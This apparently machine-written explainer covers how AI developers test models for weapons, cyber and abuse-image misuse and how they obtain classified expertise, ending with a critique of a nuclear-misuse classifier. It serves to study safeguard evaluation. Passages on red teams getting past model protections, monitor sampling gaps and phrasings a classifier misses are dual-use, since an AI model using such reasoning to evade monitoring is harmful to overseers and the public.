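# How AI developers get classified intelligence and specialist knowledge to test models for misuse

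## What must a developer know to test a model for misuse?

Misuse testing checks whether a model would help someone cause deliberate harm, and whether the measures against such help work. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, attacks on computer networks, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. Many large developers now test for weapons and network attacks under their own published policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, traces these policies to a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under them, a developer promises to add a specified protection or withhold a model if the model turns out to have a specified capability.

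A promise of that sort is only as reliable as the test behind it, and the test depends on knowledge that AI companies mostly lack. Governments keep the design of nuclear weapons secret. Virologists learn things in the lab that they never write down. Security agencies know which groups are trying to do what. A tester who generates an image of child abuse to see whether a model will produce one may also be committing a crime. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, acknowledges that information about some of these risks "may be closely guarded" and that developers may have no access to the experts they need. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

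An Amazon study of an unreleased model shows where a misuse test uses specialist knowledge. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with little scientific training write plans for CBRN attacks, some with the model's help and some with only a search engine. Specialists then marked the plans, none of which were carried out.

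### One test, from attacker to verdict

The test starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and where an AI model could help them. Amazon's participants each read roughly a page about an invented attacker. In the chemical, biological and radiological plans, he was a lone man from the "incel" subculture with $7,500 to spend. In the nuclear plans, the attacker was a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000. The researchers divided the attack into steps, from getting materials to evading defences, so that experts could mark each step separately.

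Writing such a page takes someone who has studied how real attackers behave. Without that person, a test can be run perfectly and still not show what any particular kind of attacker could do. Zhang criticises developers for routinely leaving the attacker vague, and wants them to specify six things before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Definitions of "novice", for example, vary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting test results, offers sample wording in which novices have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Amazon excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the relevant subject. A biology graduate could therefore count as a novice under STREAM's wording but not Amazon's, and two developers using these definitions could both report "no help to novices"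 without having tested the same sort of person.

A developer must also know which tasks to use in the test. Testers can't responsibly ask volunteers to grow a dangerous pathogen, so they use a proxy test, a lawful or less dangerous task in place of the harmful one. The best proxies keep the difficulty of the harmful task without the danger, such as making a harmless virus with much the same techniques as a harmful one. A single step of the process is a less realistic proxy, and a task that only calls on similar skills is less realistic still. Only a specialist can judge whether the harmless virus is as hard to make, or at which step beginners usually fail. That judgment often depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experts have and documents do not fully convey. McCaslin and colleagues' sample text therefore uses laboratory troubleshooting questions as the proxy, because expert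 consultants describe troubleshooting as a step that an attacker could not skip.

Outsiders tend to write questions with textbook answers. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute already considered such easy tasks of limited use because leading models often matched experts on them. It also told red teams (people who play the adversary) that a proxy task should be at least as easy as the harmful task it stands for. A developer can take some comfort when a model fails a task easier than the real one, but learns nothing about the real one if the failed task was harder.

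Testers also need a version of the model that will answer their questions. Released models refuse many harmful requests, and a refusal gets the same score as not knowing the answer. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Even then, testers can underrate a model if they don't know which tools a professional would connect to it. In joint pilot studies by the American and British institutes, models did better on DNA and protein tasks once they could run code and use bioinformatics software.

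Testers look for uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other tools. An attacker already has a search engine, so good answers alone do not show that a model makes anyone more dangerous. The UK AI Safety Institute, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, uses internet search as the comparison, and so did Amazon. One of Amazon's groups planned with search alone, and another had the model from the start. A third planned with search on the first day and revised with the model on the second, which let the researchers separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. In at least one field, the two effects were statistically significant and in opposite directions.

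Expertise also helps developers choose participants who resemble the attacker, judge how long such an attacker would have, and decide what to look for in the results. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises paying attention to the best performers, who may be a serious risk even when the average gain is modest. Amazon's rule compares whole groups and could miss one unusually able participant.

Researchers disagree about how formal uplift studies should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary label because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence may not support. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that developers publish three scores, for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) dissent most sharply in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real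 biological laboratory*. After trying out their laboratory protocol on volunteers, they concluded that hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how people work differently with the model. They add that regulators do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. That may be so, but a developer about to release a model does face something close to a yes-or-no question, and if it has not fixed a threshold beforehand, it can read almost any detailed description as reassuring.

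Somebody then has to mark the plans, and Amazon used 67 specialists to do it. Scientists judged the technical content, and people with backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or policing judged whether the attacker would avoid being caught. At least four specialists marked each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The researchers evidently expected experts to disagree, because they added another marker when two scores differed by three or more points on an eleven-point scale.

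A grader who is not an expert can misjudge many answers and still report a nearly correct total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to harmful questions, and 20 of them are usable. The grader catches 10 of the usable answers and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80, for a total of 18. The grader has missed half of the usable answers, and nearly half of the flagged answers are harmless. Anyone who sees only the total will think the grading is sound, because 18 is close to 20.

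The grader's total of 18 is close to the true 20 only by luck. If *x* of the 100 answers are usable, this grader reports 0.5*x* + 0.1(100 − *x*), or 10 + 0.4*x*. A model with no usable answers would score 10. If the number of usable answers doubled from 20 to 40, the score would rise only from 18 to 26. If the developer uses the grader's labels to train a classifier, a separate model that sorts harmful conversations from harmless ones, the classifier will learn from 10 dangerous answers marked safe and 8 safe ones marked dangerous.

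Amazon set its main decision rule in advance. A difference between groups had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after correcting for the number of comparisons, and be at least a tenth of the scale. It had to hold both for writing a plan and for improving one. Only the radiological field met these conditions. The experts had rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 68% of radiological cases and 69% of chemical ones, so a developer who had looked only at the quality of the answers would have rated the two fields about the same.

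Specialists also advised on how much expert-level instruction should count as worrying, and the researchers took the threshold for a plan's chance of success from the record of known past attempts. These are reasonable but rather uncertain bases for the thresholds. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, the experts' probabilities are estimates about plans that nobody will ever try.

### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

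After the radiological result, Amazon added safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect misuse. It added training examples aimed at the kinds of help the study had exposed and updated its content moderation. When retested under the same framework, the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

That sequence includes two tests that are easy to confuse. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, usually with its refusals reduced or removed, so it is reassuring when the model fails. In a safeguard test, a red team tries to get past the model's protections. If the team fails, how reassuring that is depends on its skill, time and resources. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to compare these with a real attacker's and to make up any shortfall, for example by giving the team extra access to the model.

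Capability evaluations and safeguard tests can each mislead when a developer uses one in place of the other. A model that refuses everything looks ignorant in a capability evaluation, while a safeguard test makes a model look well guarded if it knows no chemistry, because the red team gets nothing useful from it. Red teams also need someone who knows the field, since a person skilled at getting past a model's refusals may mistake a confident but wrong answer for a success.

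Raw counts of failures can also mislead. The Tech Coalition, in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), points out that 500 harmful outputs are a far higher failure rate in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million, and that a rising count may only reflect better testers. The Tech Coalition is an industry body with an interest in how the public reads its members' figures, but the arithmetic is right.

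The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise treats safeguards separately from capabilities. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Such an argument has less support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. As Zhang notes, users can disable the filters and train the refusals away, so the argument depends mostly on the capability evaluation.

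### Four kinds of missing input

A developer can gain tacit knowledge by hiring working scientists and security researchers, though they are few and expensive. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a US digital-rights group, urged that independent experts help write threat profiles and design tests, as well as take part in red teams. Secret knowledge is harder to get because the people who have it cannot lawfully share it with an uncleared engineer.

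Illegal material presents a different obstacle, because an expert may know exactly what a test should look for and still have no right to make or keep it. Testers use lawful proxies instead. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of checking whether a model will generate explicit video of adults, as partial evidence of whether it could generate such video of minors. The evidence is only partial because a model could have protections that apply to one and not the other.

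Intelligence about attackers is also often secret, but developers need it to design the test, not to judge whether an answer is technically correct. Suppose a security service learns that a group with no scientists has recruited a trained chemist. The same answers are still wrong, but the developer should now change whom it recruits as participants, how much money and time it gives them, and which steps it counts as obstacles. The attacker also affects how reliable a tool has to be, even when the software flaw it exploits is the same. A criminal gang working through thousands of targets can use a tool that mostly fails, while a spy going after one closely watched machine needs it to work the first time, so the test needs a different pass mark for each.

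Governments hold much of this intelligence. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute lists the ability to use such information in tests as one advantage of state-backed evaluators. Amazon worked from archetypes of real attackers and from past incidents, which is a sensible substitute but will tend to miss new attackers.

The scarcest input differs by field. The table is a judgement from the evidence above, and the chemical row is the least certain.

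| Field | Scarcest input | What a developer can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Secret knowledge, above all of nuclear-weapon design | Published physics; scenarios about theft and smuggling |
| Biological | Tacit laboratory skill | Troubleshooting questions; work with harmless organisms |
| Chemical | Tacit skill in production and handling, some of it closely guarded | Expert review of written plans |
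| Cyber | Intelligence about attackers and their methods | Real software and practice networks |
| Sexual images | The material itself, above all images of children | Lawful adult content and other lawful proxies |

Amazon's nuclear scenario fits the first row rather well. Participants planned how to get nuclear material, move it and take it across a border, but not how to build a bomb. Gupta and colleagues say that real cases inspired the scenario, and secrecy may have had nothing to do with the choice. Still, their finding of no material uplift in the nuclear field is about smuggling and leaves open whether the model could help with weapon design. To grade an answer on weapon design, a developer would need people who are allowed to know what a correct one looks like.

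## Which secrecy rules apply, and how can secret knowledge be passed on?

Two bodies of US law determine who may know the correct answers to questions about weapon design. Presidents set the rules for most government secrets by executive order, and Congress made separate rules for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, but the Act can also cover what a private person, or perhaps a company's model, works out alone.

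The two sets of rules also differ in who can relax them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) notes that some lawyers read a Supreme Court opinion as giving the President complete authority over classified information. On that reading, a President could give AI testers access to ordinary secrets by signing an order, but could not change the Atomic Energy Act.

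### Levels, clearances and secure rooms

The White House's executive order *Classified National Security Information*, issued in December 2009, sets three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. They must be able to identify or describe the damage, and may not classify anything if they significantly doubt the need. The information must also concern a subject on the order's list, which includes intelligence sources, weaknesses in infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.

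Anyone who wants to see such information needs a clearance (an official decision that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The need to know applies to each piece of information separately, so an AI engineer with a Top Secret clearance can't browse the government's files on chemical weapons. According to a briefing pamphlet reposted by The Black Vault, whoever holds the information is responsible for checking the other person's identity, clearance and need to know. A company can't simply apply for clearances, because agencies must establish that a person needs access before they start the process, so the developer has to find an agency that wants the developer's staff cleared.

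If the company wants to keep classified information on its own premises, it also needs a facility clearance, and its senior managers normally need personal clearances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data* in the Code of Federal Regulations, cover closed areas, storage, document destruction and computer security. The most sensitive intelligence has to stay in specially built and accredited rooms, so an AI company can't put it on the ordinary cloud servers where it does most of its work.

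### Information that can be secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act defines its own category of secret information, called Restricted Data. It covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or moved it to another category. The Act gives the Department of Energy authority over this category across the whole government (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, 2018). Lawyers call the information "born secret" because it fits the definition even if no official has marked it as secret.

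The Department of Energy's regulations leave some doubt about when privately generated information is secret. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) applies to any person, including a corporation, who generates information that might be Restricted Data (RD). New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the department's Director of Classification decides. But another part of the rules, *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (FRD and TFNI are categories derived from RD), allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing and announce the decision publicly, though without details.

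A new weapon design from a company's model might therefore be secret at once, or only after the Secretary signs. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that Restricted Data is secret from its creation, even if an undergraduate works it out independently. There is very little case law on this, and a cautious developer would act as if they were right.

Much nuclear knowledge is open. The regulations presume that basic physics and chemistry, general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material, and the generic effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing the material are classified. A developer can therefore test its model on reactor physics with a textbook and a hired physicist, but testing becomes harder when the questions are specific enough to help someone build a bomb.

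Suppose an uncleared tester asks a model about weapon design and gets a plausible answer, but doesn't know whether it is secret or nonsense. If the answer might contain Restricted Data, the company must protect it at the highest level that could apply and get the department's approval before publishing it. These requirements apply even if the answer came from public sources, since published material may still be classified and leaking information doesn't declassify it.

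A cleared expert may be unable to tell a developer whether a model's answer is correct. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* bars people with access to RD from confirming that suspected RD in the open literature is secret, or even that it is technically accurate. A private test transcript probably isn't "open literature", but marking an answer "correct" would disclose much the same thing, so the grader can safely share the mark only with people who are allowed to know the answer.

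These regulations may lapse, though the Act would remain. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, sets them to expire in July 2031 unless the Secretary extends them. The department said it would withdraw the rule if it received significant adverse comments.

### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979, an editor at the American magazine *The Progressive* sent the Energy Department an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. Howard Morland had written it from public sources and interviews. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. When the magazine decided to publish anyway, the government sued.

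In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the trial judge, Warren (1979), issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed parts of Morland's article. He found that they contained ideas that were not public. Even where the facts were public, he wrote, Morland had needed expertise to pick out the relevant information and ask the right questions. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many talented scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s did not fully account for how neutrons from one fission cause further fissions, and that no nuclear physicist noticed the omission for about a year.

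Warren considered how much faster a country could develop a nuclear weapon with the article than without it, which is close to what AI testers now call uplift. He also considered whether each possible mistake could be undone, since a court could later lift a wrongful ban on a magazine article but couldn't reverse a nuclear war.

The precedent is a temporary order from one district judge, whose reasoning was never reviewed on appeal. Other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October.

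Zhang and Henderson accept that the decision does not bind other courts, but still see a "high chance" of liability if a model assembles nuclear secrets from public sources. That seems too confident. Communicating Restricted Data is an offence only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe the data will be used that way. Zhang and Henderson reply that Warren more or less inferred this from the danger of the material, and that AI companies' own published warnings about nuclear risk could count against them. However, officials had twice told the magazine's editors that publication would help other countries get the bomb, so a developer who had received no such warning would have a better defence.

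If Zhang and Henderson are right, the law makes a company that tests for nuclear risk and publishes its worries easier to sue than one that never tests. They want the government to set clear thresholds and create a process for companies to consult it, since private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones.

They also suggest that an open-weight model might itself be "born secret" if users can extract nuclear secrets from its weights, the numbers that training produces. With a closed model, filters can block those answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. This distinction makes sense for the offence of communicating secrets, but it fits the definition of Restricted Data less well, because the weights contain the information whether or not a company filters the model's answers.

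### When harmless facts become sensitive together

Warren accepted a version of the compilation argument, which is that harmless public facts can become sensitive when someone puts them together. Both sets of secrecy rules include this idea. The executive order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the items don't reveal separately. The nuclear regulations distinguish between a few facts that reveal something secret when combined in a particular way and a large collection whose selection, arrangement or completeness makes it valuable.

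The argument applies to language models' answers, which often combine scattered facts, and also to the tests. A company might collect 500 questions about weapon production, arrange them by step, add correct answers and mark the ones its model gets wrong. Even if every fact came from a library, the file would be a fairly good study guide. The executive order would not usually cover it, because the government does not own or control it, but the Atomic Energy Act might.

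One objection to classifying compilations is that every textbook is one. If an attacker can collect the same facts, secrecy mainly hinders honest people. Warren answered that collecting them takes skill, which was a good answer in 1979. An AI model that supplies the skill is more worrying for that reason, but it also makes Warren's answer much weaker, because classification hides less from an attacker who has the model.

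Under the nuclear regulations, officials deciding whether to classify information must consider whether it would help terrorists, which favors secrecy, and whether it is already obvious to knowledgeable observers, which favors openness. Once widely available models can assemble a set of facts, it is hard to call the result secret. Zhang and Henderson end by asking whether governments should rely less on restricting information and more on stopping people from acting on it. For nuclear weapons, that seems sensible as far as it goes, because plutonium is much harder to reproduce than information.

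### Foreign staff and the British rules

AI companies hire from all over the world, but the US government normally clears only its own citizens. Sharing unclassified material with foreign staff can also be restricted. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, an employer who shares controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. This "deemed export" rule does not apply to permanent residents. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations have similar rules for military technical data.

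Both sets of regulations largely exempt published information, so a test built from journal articles is less likely to fall under them than a troubleshooting guide by someone who spent 20 years in a weapons laboratory. If a test does contain controlled technology, the company has to keep the questions, answers and logs away from some of its engineers.

The Energy Department separately controls exports of civil nuclear technology and keeps a list of countries that can receive some of it without specific permission. It added Thailand to the list in June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Quietly Clears Nuclear Tech Exports to Thailand* (2026), an unofficial summary.

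Britain classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Staff usually need a Security Check for regular access to Secret material and the more intrusive Developed Vetting for Top Secret. Companies need a facility clearance to hold either on their premises. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to make damaging disclosures. Britain has no close equivalent of Restricted Data, although its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts what anyone may disclose about plants that produce or use atomic energy.

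### Biology works differently

Biology has no counterpart to Restricted Data either. The US government can classify its own knowledge of biological weapons, but the executive order bars officials from classifying basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. A university virologist can usually publish without asking a security official, though a funder or journal may object, so much of the knowledge that worries biosecurity specialists has already been published.

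History may explain part of the difference. Many leading American academics worked on the wartime bomb project and afterwards found peacetime control of science less strange, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The federation warned Warren in 1979 that recombinant DNA might one day produce means of destruction that nobody should publish, and also raise policy questions that the public would need to discuss.

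Specialists treat such knowledge as an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. They try to limit who collects it, explains it or draws attention to it. A developer can work with these limits much more easily than with secrecy rules, because it can hire a virologist and have an answer key within weeks. But there is no official guide to which answers are too dangerous to write down, so the company has to decide for itself. It then has to protect the answer key, which may be more useful to an attacker than any of the papers it draws on.

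### Five ways to pass on secret knowledge

When the knowledge really is secret, an agency can give some of the developer's staff security clearances, test the model inside a government system, write and grade a test, release a less sensitive extract, or share only its verdict. The table compares what the developer gets from each option.

| Route | What the developer learns | What it can build | What it cannot check |
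|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the developer's staff | The secret itself, for a few people | Better-aimed tests, but little that uncleared engineers can open | Uncleared managers cannot check their own specialists' advice |
| Move the model into the government's system | Whatever summary officials release | Fixes for problems that the summary names | The prompts, the answers and the testers' skill |
| Have officials write and grade the test | Scores, perhaps by topic | Comparisons between versions of the model | Whether the questions suit the threat and the marks are right |
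| Release a less sensitive extract | Topics or warning signs, without the secret reasons for them | Classifiers, training examples and its own tests | What officials left out |
| Return only a verdict | Pass or fail | A release decision, or a refusal to discuss the whole subject | Almost everything behind the verdict |

Clearing staff gives the developer the fullest knowledge, but the developer can use little of it to build tests or safeguards. A cleared employee can see that a test is looking for the wrong thing, but may be unable to tell her uncleared colleagues why. She also cannot put what she knows into ordinary training data. The nuclear regulations treat anything in electronic form that contains or reveals classified information as classified, so a classifier trained on secret examples would probably be classified too. If so, the company could not run it on its public service, where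 it would be needed.

Nuclear-weapon design information is even harder to obtain. Access to Restricted Data, the category it falls under, generally requires the Energy Department's Q clearance, which PolicyRisk describes as equivalent to Top Secret. The department issues permits that give private companies access to some Restricted Data, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Categories of available information* excludes Top Secret material and weapon design from these permits. A developer would need another arrangement, such as a government contract.

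The second route is to test the model inside a classified environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed its 2024 work with the US nuclear agency was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose the findings. CAISI also tests models in classified settings. Officials there can ask the model anything and compare its answers with what they know. But the developer has to trust them with a valuable model and send a new copy whenever the model changes. The secure system may also lack the public service's web tools, monitoring and account checks, in which case officials are not testing the product that people use.

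Officials can leave the model on the company's own servers if their questions are not secret, even if the marking key is. The model's answers are a bigger problem, because an accurate one could leave Restricted Data in the company's logs, and nobody at the company has the clearance to recognise it. To avoid this, officials must either keep the questions shallow or move the model off the company's servers.

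Detailed marks can also give away the answer key. If officials mark 100 answers right or wrong and return every mark, they can reveal up to 100 bits, one for each answer. A single total between 0 and 100 reveals at most about 6.7 bits (log₂ 101), and a pass or fail at most one. Officials who want to protect the key will therefore prefer to return a total, although a total can hide bad grading.

A less sensitive extract of the secret material is the most useful form for building safeguards. The executive order encourages officials to put secrets in a separate addendum or to write a version at the lowest possible classification level. The US nuclear agency did something similar when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for a classifier. The company may still have to guard such an extract. The Energy Department, for example, has a lower category for unclassified but controlled nuclear information,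 which people can see without a clearance but which is not public.

Any gaps in an extract will probably also appear in the developer's own tests. Suppose an extract covers eight of ten dangerous topics, and attackers ask about all ten equally often. A classifier that catches 90% of questions on the eight topics and none on the other two will catch 72% overall. If the developer wrote its test from the extract, it will measure 90% and have no reason to suspect a problem. Only somebody who knows the missing topics can find the error, so officials need to write at least part of the test.

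A developer that receives only a verdict doesn't know what to fix. It can delay the release or make the model refuse a whole subject, including nuclear engineering students' homework questions. It could also change one thing at a time and resubmit the model, but the sequence of verdicts would gradually reveal what officials were looking for, so they may limit the number of attempts.

Under an emergency exception in the executive order, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible when that is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The exception might apply if a public model were already giving out a working weapon design, but it almost certainly would not cover a routine test before release.

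An agency can also combine the routes. One or two cleared employees could watch officials test the model in a secure room while engineers outside build a classifier from an extract. Although the cleared employees could not tell the engineers which topics the extract left out, they could alert the officials, who have the authority to write a fuller one.

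## How did the US nuclear agency and Anthropic work together?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combined several of these routes in its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA tested Claude in a secure environment, gave the company some general results, and later wrote a list of warning signs that the company's engineers could use. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier meant to identify people seeking help with nuclear weapons. Nearly all the public information about the project comes from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe the project worked.

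### From secret tests to a list of warning signs

Anthropic and NNSA formally became partners in February 2024, and NNSA started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April. The red-teaming began about six months before President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. Anthropic claims to be the first leading AI developer to have worked with the agency on such evaluations. According to Axios, the company used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

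Both models were apparently public before NNSA began testing them, so the pilot came too late to influence the decision to release either one. Officials and engineers could still learn from the pilot how to run such a test. The Top Secret environment let the agency's experts ask about Restricted Data without leaving any in Anthropic's ordinary logs.

By May 2025, Anthropic relied on this arrangement for its nuclear assessments. In the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it did not run nuclear or radiological tests itself. NNSA ran the tests and shared "only high-level metrics and guidance", which Anthropic did not publish.

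The same system card describes two levels of danger that nominally cover every kind of CBRN weapon. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to get and use such a weapon. At the higher level, it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic judged that its models were far from the higher level, but the test results it published to support this judgment were all biological. Readers can't tell what NNSA found or how much its findings affected the judgment.

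After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started to build safeguards together. NNSA drew on its tests to write a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic.

Such a list can leave out the secret reasons for each sign, but an adversary who read it would still learn which questions to ask. NNSA presumably had to choose signs specific enough to catch a weapon designer and general enough to release.

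### How Anthropic built and tested the classifier

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the indicators into a classifier, which the company compares to an email spam filter. To test it, they needed conversations already known to be harmful or harmless. Because Anthropic wanted to protect its users' privacy and NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, they chose synthetic prompts. NNSA provided some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more.

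FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined its approach based on the agency's comments and repeated the cycle.

NNSA's check guards against wrong labels but not missing topics, because NNSA provided both the indicators and the example prompts. If it left a topic out of one because the topic was too sensitive, it may well have left it out of the other too.

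Another possible weakness is that Anthropic's account does not make clear whether the final scores came from prompts the classifier had not been trained on. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. This is normal if engineers set some prompts aside for the final test, but if they reused the same ones, the scores would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

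In what Anthropic called preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

Anthropic did not publish the number of harmless prompts, but it can be estimated from these three figures. There were no false alarms, so every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These were 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

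The 96% accuracy in Anthropic's announcement depends heavily on that mixture. The same classifier would have scored 97.4% if half the prompts had been harmful. In real traffic, where perhaps one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. The detection rate is more informative. The test had about 220 harmful prompts, so the usual statistical margin would put that rate between 91% and 97% for similar conversations. The classifier might miss many more harmful questions if an attacker disguised them.

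### How many false alarms could there be?

A test can produce no false alarms even when the true false-alarm rate is above zero. If that rate is *r* and the test uses *n* harmless prompts, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Statisticians often call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time, which is the case here when *r* is above about 3/*n*.

If 150 of the 300 prompts had been harmless (*n* = 150), the true rate could be as high as 2%, or 20,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations. If only 80 had been harmless, it could be as high as 3.75%, or 37,500 false flags.

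Those flags would be easier to accept if a small number of them included most of the harmful conversations, but attempts to build nuclear weapons are extremely rare. The table is based on the assumptions that there are ten harmful conversations for every million harmless ones and that the classifier catches 94.8% of the harmful ones.

| True false-alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms in 80 prompts | False flags per million harmless conversations | Flags that are real |
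|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| 1% | 45% | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 3.75% | 5% | 37,500 | About 1 in 4,000 |

A small team could review every flag in the first row, but in the last row it would probably give up or dismiss flags without reading them properly. Anthropic's test fits the first row best, but it can't rule out the others with much confidence.

The million conversations in this example are like the harmless ones in the test, which presumably concerned reactors, medicine and similar subjects. Most people ask Claude about other things, such as recipes, which the classifier should rarely flag. The false-alarm rate across all of Claude's traffic is therefore probably much lower than the rate for nuclear conversations.

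To show that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.01%, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. A language model can write that many quickly, but NNSA's experts would need 500 hours to check the labels at one minute each. They probably don't need to check them all, because a published exam question for nuclear engineering students is harmless almost by definition. How the classifier treats such questions also matters most to the students.

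### What happened with real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, the company was already using it on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier soon wrongly flagged some conversations about the news, after events in the Middle East had led more people to talk about nuclear weapons.

Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. This context allowed the system to recognise that people were discussing current events. If the second step correctly cleared 99% of 37,500 false flags, only 375 would remain for people to read. But it could also clear a real attempt by mistake, and Anthropic gives no error rate for this step.

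The classifier also caught some prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is a better test than one written by the classifier's designers, since the red-teamers weren't tailoring their prompts to it. But Anthropic describes the prompts as deliberately concerning, and doesn't say how many there were or whether the classifier missed any.

Anthropic concludes that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic, but the evidence for this is rather limited. Reviewers can count false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but they can't count the harmful conversations the classifier misses, because nobody reads the millions it doesn't flag. The company can estimate how many it misses by planting test conversations, as its red team did by accident, though the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the tests resemble real misuse.

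Judging flagged conversations is harder because Anthropic can see them but doesn't have NNSA's classified knowledge. Under the arrangement Anthropic describes, NNSA worked with synthetic prompts, not users' conversations. Anthropic decided that the flagged conversations about the Middle East were harmless, which was probably easy. A technical question from a competent engineer would be harder to judge, and NNSA's knowledge would be most useful there.

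How much the classifier catches also depends on how much traffic it monitors. If it checked a random 10% of conversations, it would catch only about 9.5% of harmful ones, although someone who held 20 harmful conversations would have an 86% chance of being flagged at least once. The 86% figure applies only if the classifier's mistakes are independent. If a user has found a way of phrasing questions that it doesn't detect, it may miss all 20.

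### Is there anything for the classifier to protect?

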